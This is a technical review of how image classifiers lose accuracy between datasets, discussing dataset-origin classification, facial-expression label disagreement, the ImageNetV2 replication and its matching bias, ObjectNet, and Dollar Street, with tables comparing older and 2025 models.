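- They split YFCC at random into three pseudo-collections and asked a network to tell these apart. With up to 10,000 images in each and no augmentation, it learned every training image but scored about 33% on new ones, which is chance. With 100,000 images in each, it couldn't even learn the training set.
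- With the real collections, more training images helped. Accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million.
- Augmentation, which makes individual images harder to memorise, also helped. With 10,000 images per collection and no augmentation, accuracy was only 43.2%.
- They froze the trained network and used its features to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. This gave 27.7% accuracy, against 6.7% for a network with random parameters. The network had therefore learned something about the content of images, though far less than networks trained to produce general features, the best of which reached 76.7%.

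These controls rule out memorisation, but the network could still have relied on technical traces. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and distorted the colours, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these tests missed the most important trace. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to fit a network's input leaves subtle marks. Saleknia and Sabokrou took networks trained on the same three collections and tested them on 1,000 artificial textures with no content, each 100 pixels wide. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of these to DataComp, where small images are common. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9% when the pair trained and tested a network on images first shrunk to 112 pixels and then enlarged.

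The collections also differ in content. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) replaced each image with a one-sentence caption written by a vision-language model. A classifier given only the captions named the right collection 63.8% of the time, about 30 points above chance. Captions are very unlikely to preserve resizing marks, so content alone is enough to produce this result. The researchers also found that YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes and DataComp towards digital graphics. It remains unclear how much the original network relied on content and how much on resizing marks, because either could have supported much of its score.

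The 84.7% figure shows that the images in these collections differ, but only a test on the task can show how much accuracy a model would lose by moving between them. If every image in one collection had a faint mark in the corner, a network could name the source perfectly, yet a cow classifier might lose no accuracy when moved from one collection to the other. Conversely, if two groups label random halves of the same photographs by different rules, no network can tell the halves apart from the images, but a model trained on one group's labels will make "errors" on the other's.

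Liu and He came closer to such a test by training networks on each of the six collections to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair. On each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss, a measure of error, but the other networks' disadvantage varied a lot. On DataComp images, the loss was 1.77 for the network trained there, 1.79 for the one trained on LAION and 2.67 for the one trained on YFCC. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with no more images in total, had the lowest average loss. These losses are for the pairing task and can't be converted into points of accuracy at recognising objects.

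### Facial expressions and disagreement about labels

Vague categories are a particular problem in facial expression recognition, where a program assigns a face to a class such as "happy", "afraid" or "neutral". Jamróz and colleagues compared three models on three collections that share seven such classes. A model called DAN had the largest relative fall in accuracy, from 76% on RAF-DB, the collection it was trained on, to 37% on another collection, ExpW.

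*Distract Your Attention* (2021) reported 89.7% for DAN on RAF-DB, so this copy may not have been well trained. But the other two models show much the same pattern, including POSTER++, which scored 92% on test images from the collection it was trained on.

| Model | RAF-DB model on RAF-DB | RAF-DB model on ExpW | ExpW model on ExpW | Difficulty (points) | Transfer loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
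| DAN | 76% | 37% | 60% | 16 | 23 |
| POSTER++ | 92% | 52% | 73% | 19 | 21 |
| DMUE | 80% | 47% | 65% | 15 | 18 |

A little under half of each drop in score comes from the test collection being harder. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which used models trained on each collection's own images, also found that RAF-DB was the easiest of the collections it compared and ExpW the hardest.

The rest is transfer loss. Jamróz and colleagues suspect that the makers of the collections labelled expressions by different conventions, so the loss may not mean that the models classify ExpW faces poorly. Li and Deng reached a similar view in *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* (2019) after testing seven expression collections against each other. Average accuracy fell from 63.8% when models were tested on the collection they were trained on to 39.4% when they were tested on the others. Neither group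 relabelled images to test the explanation.

There is good evidence that people disagree about expressions. One trained annotator labeled most of the images in AffectNet, the third collection in the study by Jamróz and colleagues. *AffectNet* (2017) reports that two annotators independently labeled 36,000 images and chose the same category for only 60.7% of them. They had 11 categories, including "none" and "uncertain", so this agreement rate is not a ceiling for a model that chooses among seven. For *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021), Kim and Wallraven picked 800 confusing AffectNet images and asked 13 people to relabel them. Of these people's votes, 83% differed from the original label, but because the images were chosen for being confusing, this figure is a poor estimate for the whole collection.

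Disagreement between annotators can add to either part of a gap, difficulty or transfer loss. If ExpW's annotators were inconsistent, no model could predict their labels well, and the effect would count as difficulty. If they consistently followed a rule of their own, such as calling a faint smile "neutral", a model trained on ExpW would learn the rule but one trained on RAF-DB would not. The effect would then count as transfer loss, even if both models detected the smile equally well. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found consistent differences of this kind when it compared men and women whose faces showed the same smile-related muscle movements. The share labelled "happy" differed considerably between the sexes in ExpW and AffectNet, but less in RAF-DB.

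Labels are unlikely to explain all of the transfer loss. Models trained on RAF-DB scored 18 to 23 points below ExpW-trained models when tested on ExpW, while the gap for ExpW-trained models tested on RAF-DB was only 5 to 15 points. Differences in labelling alone give no obvious reason for this imbalance, but image quality could. Faces in ExpW are between 23 and 180 pixels wide, while RAF-DB images average 425, so a model trained on RAF-DB has trained on few small, blurred faces. The mix of classes also matters. ExpW has a great many neutral faces, and the POSTER++ model trained on it labelled too many AffectNet faces neutral.

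To measure the share of the gap due to labels, researchers would need to have one team of annotators relabel a sample from each collection, then score the same models against the new labels.

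## Collecting ImageNet again: ImageNetV2

Torralba and Efros compared collections with different makers and purposes, and classifiers unsurprisingly lost accuracy when moved between them. Recht and colleagues tested a case where the gap should have been close to zero. They repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test images, then scored existing models on the new images.

Most researchers use the 2012 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Its makers never published the labels of the official test set, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images. By the time ImageNetV2 appeared, developers had tuned models against these images for years. The new set has 10,000 images, ten per class.

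### Repeating the procedure

ImageNet's validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, so the team searched Flickr again. They searched for the synonyms that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists for each class. They chose a slightly later period because the good pictures from the original period might already be in ImageNet. Most of the new photographs date from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012, and the team added a second year for classes with too few images. They sorted results by upload date, since Flickr's "relevance" order may itself depend on a classifier trained on ImageNet. The search produced 208,145 candidate images.

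Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then filtered the candidates as workers had for ImageNet. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one class, and selected the pictures that showed it. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, whose selection frequency averaged 0.71.

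Selection frequency varies a lot between classes. Workers nearly always accepted pictures of African elephants, but many took "nail" to mean a fingernail instead of the fastener. The team therefore sorted each class's validation images into five bins by selection frequency and chose ten new images per class in the same proportions across the bins. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73. Finally, the researchers reviewed the whole set and replaced wrong or near-duplicate images, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" images showed models or statues, so they replaced some of these with images of live sharks.

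The ImageNetV2 team also built CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. One researcher did the job of the original student labellers, picking images for the same keywords in the same proportions. Another did the job of the original researchers, removing unclear images. The team didn't run any models on either new set until it was finished.

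### Lower scores in almost the same order

Every model lost accuracy. The drops were 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These are some of the models:

| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
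| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |

The order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first to third on ImageNet, for example, but it still scored within a fraction of a point of the new leader. A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

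new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19. On CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69.

A slope above 1 counts against the idea that developers had overfitted their models to the validation images. The line gives 46.4% on the new images for a model that scored 60% on the old ones, and 68.6% for one that scored 80%, so a 20-point gain on the old images corresponds to a gain of about 22 points on the new ones. Overfitting would make the gains smaller on the new images and the slope less than 1, because later models have been through more rounds of tuning and more of their score would be specific to the old images.

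Tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but a cross-validation experiment makes that less likely. The team held out five sets of 50,000 ImageNet training images, one at a time, and each time trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images plus the validation images. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose label is among the model's five best guesses, was about 92.6% on each held-out set, compared with 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the validation images in particular, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out training images.

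A slope above 1 is also roughly what a harder test should produce, because scores can't exceed 100% and the gap has to shrink near the top. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

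accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but vary just as much in difficulty, each classifier's Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount. The measured drops are close to each other, at 0.31 for AlexNet (from 0.16 to −0.15) and 0.36 for PNASNet (from 0.95 to 0.59). A single shift in difficulty therefore accounts for most of the pattern, although the team stresses that this model of difficulty is only an illustration.

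### In what sense are the new images harder?

The team tested several explanations on CIFAR-10.1, where retraining is cheap.

- **Near-duplicates.** The team counted near-copies in the training set for about 8% of the original test images, more than twice the share that Barz and Denzler found. Even so, these added only about 0.6 points to the score of a model with 93% accuracy.
- **Unsuitable settings.** Retuning a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8% at most.
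- **Unfamiliar images.** Adding half of the new images to the training set changed accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. This suggests that most of the gap is difficulty and little of it transfer loss. But it is a weak test, since the additions made up only 2% of the training images.
- **A visible difference.** A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, close to guessing. A check of this kind can evidently miss a shift that costs a classifier eight points, at least with only 3,200 training images.

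The new images may not be harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of images in each set that were hardest for the models. They scored 0.8 points higher on average on the new images, a difference well within the noise.

On ImageNet, selection frequency mattered a great deal. The team drew two more test sets from the same candidates. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

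| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The drop disappears on the set with the easiest images. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes, yet the models' average score differs by up to 14 points between them. This difference is as large as the full range of scores among the models developed after AlexNet. An ImageNet model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how strictly the test images were filtered.

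### Matching on a noisy measurement

Accuracy dropped by 12 points even though the team had matched selection frequency, which strongly affects scores. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. The estimate is right on average for any given image, but among images with the same estimate, the true frequency depends on where they came from. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time as a match for the first pile. On the next ten flips, those fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

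Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear photograph and a 60% chance of selecting an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear, because they have already been filtered, compared with only 30% of the raw Flickr candidates. Ten workers judge every image. For each ImageNet image, the researchers pick a Flickr image that the same number of workers selected.

| Workers who selected the image | Share of ImageNet images | Clear images among these in ImageNet | Clear images among their Flickr matches |
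|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 9 | 32% | 97% | 80% |
| 8 | 18% | 86% | 41% |
| 7 | 9% | 52% | 10% |
| 6 or fewer | 13% | 8% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 61% |

The two sets have identical measured frequencies, averaging 0.84, but only 61% of the new images are clear. If new workers judged both sets, the old one would average 0.84 again and the new one only 0.78. A classifier that correctly classifies 90% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones would score 82% on the old set and 74.3% on the new one, a gap of almost eight points caused entirely by the matching.

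More workers reduce the bias but never remove it entirely. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution for ImageNet and Beta(α, β) for the Flickr candidates. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows ImageNet's distribution, and the rest follows the Flickr distribution. For α = β = 2, the Flickr share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

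### How much of the drop remains

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge whether each image matched its label, mixing old and new images in the same grids. Workers matched the original images to their labels 85.2% of the time on average, and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time. The new set scored 4.5 points lower than the original, although it had earlier appeared to score 2 points higher.

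These workers had to meet a quality requirement that the original workers did not, but the bias also appears in the original data. When the researchers repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected under this explanation.

They then estimated what models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Even 40 workers give a noisy measurement, so giving more weight to the images they selected often still leaves some bias, and the researchers tried two corrections for it. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, leaves out one worker at a time and uses the resulting changes to estimate the remaining bias. The other correction fits curves to the unseen true frequencies and to the way accuracy depends on them.

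| Method | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the 40 workers' selections | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with the jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Fitted curves for the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, about 8 of the nearly 12 points come from the test set being harder than intended. Models do get these images wrong, but that is poor evidence that ImageNet models fail on new images of the same kind. The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 (for the models in this study) to 1.01 ± 0.09. Later models then gain about as much on the new images as on the old ones, so there is still no sign of growing overfitting.

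The remaining 3.6 points have several possible causes. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what they are shown, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. The original images also passed two sets of judges, one around 2010 and one for the replication, while the new images passed only the second. Part of the remainder may also come from a real difference between the original and new images, or from overfitting that affects all models equally.

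Images with several valid labels may also contribute to the drop, since ImageNet counts only one label as correct. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the drop comes from a higher share of such images in ImageNetV2. Across 315 models, the gap was much smaller under a measure that allows as many answers as an image has valid labels.

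How much of the accuracy gap images with several valid labels explain depends on how annotators count labels. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate, from samples of 1,000 images, that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels. Even if models were 50 points less accurate on such images, this 4.4-point difference would produce a gap of only 2.2 points. But *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2 images and found more than one label for 48% of them, which would allow a larger effect.

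Some ImageNetV2 labels are wrong despite the 33 rounds of checking. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) looked at the images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. According to an independent human relabelling, 67% of these images in ImageNetV2 had a wrong label, compared with 61% in the original validation set, so wrong labels lower the scores on both sets.

### Models from 2025

Current models lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2. The table compares their scores with what the 2019 line would predict. In a zero-shot test, the model receives the names of the 1,000 classes and picks the one that best fits the picture, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. For a linear probe, researchers freeze the network and train one simple layer on top with ImageNet's training images. The zero-shot scores come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and the linear-probe scores from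 *DINOv3* (2025).

| Model | Test | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap (points) | ImageNetV2 score on the 2019 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G/14 | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 80.2% | 5.2 | 74.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 | 74.2% |
| DFN | Zero-shot | 84.3% | 78.3% | 6.0 | 73.4% |
| LiT-22B | Zero-shot | 85.9% | 80.9% | 5.0 | 75.1% |
| Perception Encoder G/14 | Linear probe | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 | 78.9% |
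| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 | 78.7% |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 77.9% |
| AIMv2 | Linear probe | 87.9% | 79.5% | 8.4 | 77.4% |
| DINOv2 | Linear probe | 87.3% | 79.5% | 7.8 | 76.7% |
| ViT-22B | Linear probe, slightly different protocol | 89.5% | 83.2% | 6.3 | 79.1% |

All ten results are above the line, but the line is based on models that scored at most 83% on ImageNet, and a straight line predicts poorly near the top of the scale. A fairer prediction subtracts 0.36 from each model's Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the same drop as PNASNet's. This predicts 81.1% for the linear probe on Perception Encoder, which scored 81.6%, and 75.6% for the same network tested zero-shot, which scored 80.2%. The linear probes therefore score roughly as expected from the 2019 results, while the zero-shot models score clearly higher.

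Results from a smaller zero-shot model confirm this without extrapolation. The B-size Perception Encoder scores 78.4% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 78.3% that ResNet-152 scored in 2019. But it scores 71.7% on ImageNetV2, compared with 67.0% for ResNet-152.

Training a probe on ImageNet's images and labels adds 3.9 points to the large Perception Encoder's accuracy on the validation images but only 1.4 on ImageNetV2, which suggests that much of what the probe learns is specific to the original collection. Part of what it learns is probably labelling mistakes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A classifier that always named something in the picture would therefore score at most about 88%. The probe scores 89.3%, so it must reproduce some of the mistakes,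 presumably because the training labels contain similar ones.

It is unclear which change in the models narrowed the gaps. Most of the 2019 networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Perception Encoder trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images and 22 million videos, and it takes larger images as input than most of the older networks. DINOv3 learned from images without captions or labels. ImageNetV2's photographs have also been on Flickr for more than a decade, so a web crawl of billions of images may include some of them. LiT-22B trained on a private Google dataset that Bolya and colleagues suspect was tuned for ImageNet.

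### Can a benchmark with the wrong level still rank models?

In 2019, ImageNet models that scored higher on the validation images nearly always scored higher on ImageNetV2 too, although accuracy was 12 points lower there. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on the original and new test sets was similarly closely correlated in many other settings, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for microscope images of tissue.

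This kind of trend holds best among models built in similar ways. In the table above, the AIMv2 probe scores 2.5 points higher than the zero-shot Perception Encoder on ImageNet but 0.7 points lower on ImageNetV2. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) plots ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on four shifted test sets and finds that vision-only models and models trained with captions follow two separate lines. With the two groups pooled, the correlation drops to zero on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

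The relationship can also be negative, so that models with higher accuracy on the old images have lower accuracy on the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when training labels contain mistakes and the images have many nuisance features, which are features irrelevant to the true label. A model can fit the mistaken labels by relying on nuisance features. This does little harm on images from the same source, but it can cause many errors when those features change. The order of models reverses in at least one practical case, the detection of AI-made images.

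ImageNet accuracy predicts performance even less well when the task itself changes. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 pretrained networks on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton under a microscope or recognising individual beluga whales. For each task, Stevens froze the network and trained a simple classifier on the task's own labels. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the average score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55, where 1 means they rank the networks identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Among networks above 75% on ImageNet, it was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.65. Some weakening is expected in this group because the networks have similar ImageNet scores.

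From this correlation of 0.42, Stevens estimates that when two networks both score above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench about 30% of the time. Stevens uses the formula (1 − ρ)/2, which is exact for a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the figure is closer to 36%.

This result is compatible with the wildlife trend Miller and colleagues found, because they compared accuracy on the same wildlife task under old and new conditions, while BioBench compares accuracy on everyday objects with accuracy on specialised biological tasks. Of the networks Stevens lists, SigLIP 2 has both the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest BioBench average, 43.5 out of 100. But AIMv2 and DINOv2, which tie at 86.7% on ImageNet, average 36.9 and 41.7 on BioBench. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of organisms,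 matches DINOv2's BioBench average with only 80.0% on ImageNet.

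## Objects photographed in people's homes: ObjectNet and Dollar Street

ImageNet and ImageNetV2 consist mostly of Flickr photographs, which people chose to share. Such pictures tend to show an object the right way up and in its usual surroundings. To avoid this selection, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph their own belongings in assigned rooms and positions. Models trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. By 2025 the best models had recovered most of the loss.

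### Photographs made to order

The ObjectNet team listed 420 common household objects and dropped those that were rare, dangerous, confusing or hard to move. This left 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs with their phones. An app offered each worker ten objects, and the worker picked one they had at hand. The app then randomly assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. To show the rotation, it drew a box over the camera view with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the object to match. Workers almost never saw a picture of the object, because an example could have steered them towards things that looked like it.

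The random assignment works like a control in an experiment. If teapots and T-shirts appear equally often in every room, a model can't use the room to help identify the object.

Workers sent in 95,824 photographs for ObjectNet, and the team kept 50,000. The most common problem, in 23% of the photographs, was that workers without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Checkers rejected only clear violations, to avoid removing objects that were merely hard to recognise.

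The controls are not perfect. Workers matched the rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are hard to place upside down. The objects are also limited to ones that are small enough to carry and safe to handle.

To keep ObjectNet out of training data, its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model's parameters. Every image also has a red border one pixel wide, which makes copies easier to find in other collections. Evaluators remove the border before testing.

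### The drop in 2019

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own images of the 113 shared classes. The networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of narrowing. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects, so most of the photographs are clear enough for a person to identify the object.

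To see which controls mattered, the team compared ResNet-152's accuracy in the best and worst setting for each class. Averaged over classes, the difference was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. Accuracy in the best settings came close to its ImageNet level, and the team concluded that the controls account for much of the drop.

This breakdown probably overstates their effect. The team ranked the settings by measured accuracy, so random variation adds to the difference between best and worst. Each shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. Suppose a network's true accuracy in every room is 29%, ResNet-152's average. Its measured accuracy in each room then has a standard deviation of 7 points, and chance alone will put the best of the four rooms about 15 points above the worst on average. For the three viewpoints, the same calculation gives about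 10 points. These differences are smaller for classes that the network nearly always gets wrong, but chance could still explain much of the reported effect of rooms and viewpoints.

Barbu and colleagues obtained firmer evidence about the size of the transfer loss by retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs of the shared classes. This was a single exception to their own licence.

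| ObjectNet training images per class | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

Training on eight images per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other collections, compared with ten points here. Retraining the layer on 64 images per class recovered 21 points, roughly half of the gap, so at least that much was transfer loss. The rest could be difficulty or transfer loss in the earlier layers, which the team left unchanged.

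### Whole scenes and cropped objects

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that ObjectNet mixes up two tasks. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object from close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several objects in a room. A network that answers "table" for a photograph of a cup on a table gets no credit, even though the photograph does show a table.

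Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and tested the networks on only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published. When Borji ran the same code on both the full and the cropped photographs, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The second comparison is fairer because Borji's code gave lower scores on full photographs than the original study did. It possibly did so because it didn't average predictions over altered copies of each image. The most striking gain was for bananas, where accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. The networks still scored 25 to 35 points below their ImageNet accuracy, and Borji agreed that they generalise badly to ObjectNet.

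Cropping removes competing objects, but it also cuts away most of the room and makes the object larger in the network's input, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from each change. Which score is more relevant depends on the use. A phone app that names whatever the user points at gets the whole scene, whereas a robot may have another program that finds objects first.

Object detectors, which locate and label objects in a scene, also score lower on ObjectNet photographs. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, took two detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object, and tested them on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 shared classes. Average precision (AP) fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 for one detector and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. Object size doesn't explain the drop, since nearly all ObjectNet objects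 are large and large objects are the easiest to detect in COCO. But Borji marked only one object per photograph. If a detector correctly finds an unmarked cup next to the marked bowl, the test may count the cup as a false alarm, so the true drop is probably smaller.

### Scores in 2025

The zero-shot scores in the next table come from Bolya and colleagues and the linear-probe scores from *DINOv3*. Only the probes learn from ImageNet's labels. The zero-shot ObjectNet scores cover the 113 shared classes.

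| Model | Test | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G/14 | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 88.2% | −2.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 88.0% | −3.0 |
| LiT-22B | Zero-shot | 85.9% | 87.6% | −1.7 |
| DFN | Zero-shot | 84.3% | 79.6% | 4.7 |
| Perception Encoder B/16 | Zero-shot | 78.4% | 71.9% | 6.5 |
| Perception Encoder G/14 | Linear probe | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |
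| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
| DINOv2 | Linear probe | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 |
| ViT-22B, supervised | Linear probe, slightly different protocol | 89.5% | 74.3% | 15.2 |
| ViT-e, supervised | Linear probe, slightly different protocol | 89.3% | 71.5% | 17.8 |
| ViT-G, supervised | Linear probe, slightly different protocol | 89.0% | 69.6% | 19.4 |

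Three zero-shot models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog and five kinds of turtle, whereas few of the 113 household classes in the ObjectNet score are that similar to each other. When Bolya and colleagues tested the largest Perception Encoder on all 313 ObjectNet classes, its score fell from 88.2% to 79.0%. Wrong labels also lower the ImageNet score, while ObjectNet's workers knew what they were photographing. A proper measure of the gap would compare each model's ObjectNet score with its ImageNet accuracy on only the 113 shared classes, as Barbu and colleagues did in 2019.

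Models have still improved on ObjectNet since 2019. ResNet-152 and the small Perception Encoder have almost identical ImageNet accuracies, but they score 29% and 71.9% on ObjectNet. Some of this 43-point difference may come from the list of possible answers, if ResNet-152's predictions could be any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and Perception Encoder's were limited to the 113 shared with ObjectNet. This probably isn't the main reason, because the linear probes learned all 1,000 classes and the best still reach about 80%.

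### Why newer models lose less

The most obvious difference is that Perception Encoder was trained on thousands of times as many images as ResNet-152. A collection of that size contains many more objects lying on the floor, seen from above or partly hidden in a messy kitchen. Captions don't seem to be essential, because DINOv3 was trained without them and its probe scores within about a point of Perception Encoder's.

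Larger networks also help. Between the smallest and largest Perception Encoder, accuracy rises by 16 points on ObjectNet but only 7 on ImageNet. However, the largest version also takes images twice as wide and high, which should make small objects in a large scene easier to recognise. Size alone is not enough. EVA-CLIP, with about 18 billion parameters, scores 71.9% with a linear probe, while Perception Encoder reaches 80.2% with fewer than 2 billion. A much smaller network can also recover much of the lost accuracy. The small Perception Encoder does so with only about 90 million parameters in its image network, though it learned partly by imitating the largest version.

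The training procedure also affects accuracy on ObjectNet. Bolya and colleagues raised it by 2.4 points without new images, by randomly cropping, mirroring and changing the brightness of the training images. Further training that included 22 million videos added 1.1 points on ObjectNet and 0.2 on ImageNet.

Another possible explanation is that the newer models have trained on the test photographs. ObjectNet has been online since 2019, so later web crawls may contain some of it. CLIP, an early model, could not have trained on them, because its training set is older than the ObjectNet photographs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it. On the other test sets that paper examined, overlapping images raised scores by at most 0.6 points. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024)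 argues that this analysis is too lenient, because the overlapping images may differ from the rest of a test set in other ways. It found training images similar to test images in a public part of CLIP's training data, and suggests that these explain CLIP's good results on photographs from new sources.

Training on similar images is weaker exposure to the test set than training on copies, though. A training set with many different kitchens will contain pictures that resemble ObjectNet's, and the resulting gain should carry over to kitchens in neither collection. Only copies of ObjectNet's photographs, or other pictures of the same objects, would count as leakage.

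ObjectNet can also influence a model through the choice of training settings. Bolya and colleagues chose Perception Encoder's settings partly by the average score on six benchmarks, including ObjectNet. This may have raised the model's score a little, but tuning had only small effects in the Kaggle competitions, so it is unlikely to explain a recovery of this size. Wider training data is the best-supported explanation, with larger networks and better training also contributing.

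The 40-point drop was therefore a result about networks trained on ImageNet, and not every model will show it on ObjectNet. Even a single network can have two different gaps. The largest Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on the shared classes when it picks from their names, and 80.2% when it classifies images through a layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Changing either the training collection or the test set can change the gap, so anyone who quotes a gap needs to name both.

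### Dollar Street: the same objects in richer and poorer homes

ObjectNet varies how objects are positioned in a room but, unlike Dollar Street, doesn't sort its photographs by household. Dollar Street contains pictures of everyday things, such as toothbrushes and toilet paper, from homes around the world, along with each household's location and income. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) describes 38,479 images from 63 countries. Monthly incomes, based on the households' own reports, range from $27 to $19,671 per adult equivalent, a measure that adjusts for household size.

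In 2019, De Vries and colleagues tested publicly available recognition systems on Dollar Street and found that they did worse on household items from poorer homes. The version that *DINOv2* (2023) describes has 16,073 images of 94 concepts, from 289 households in 54 countries.

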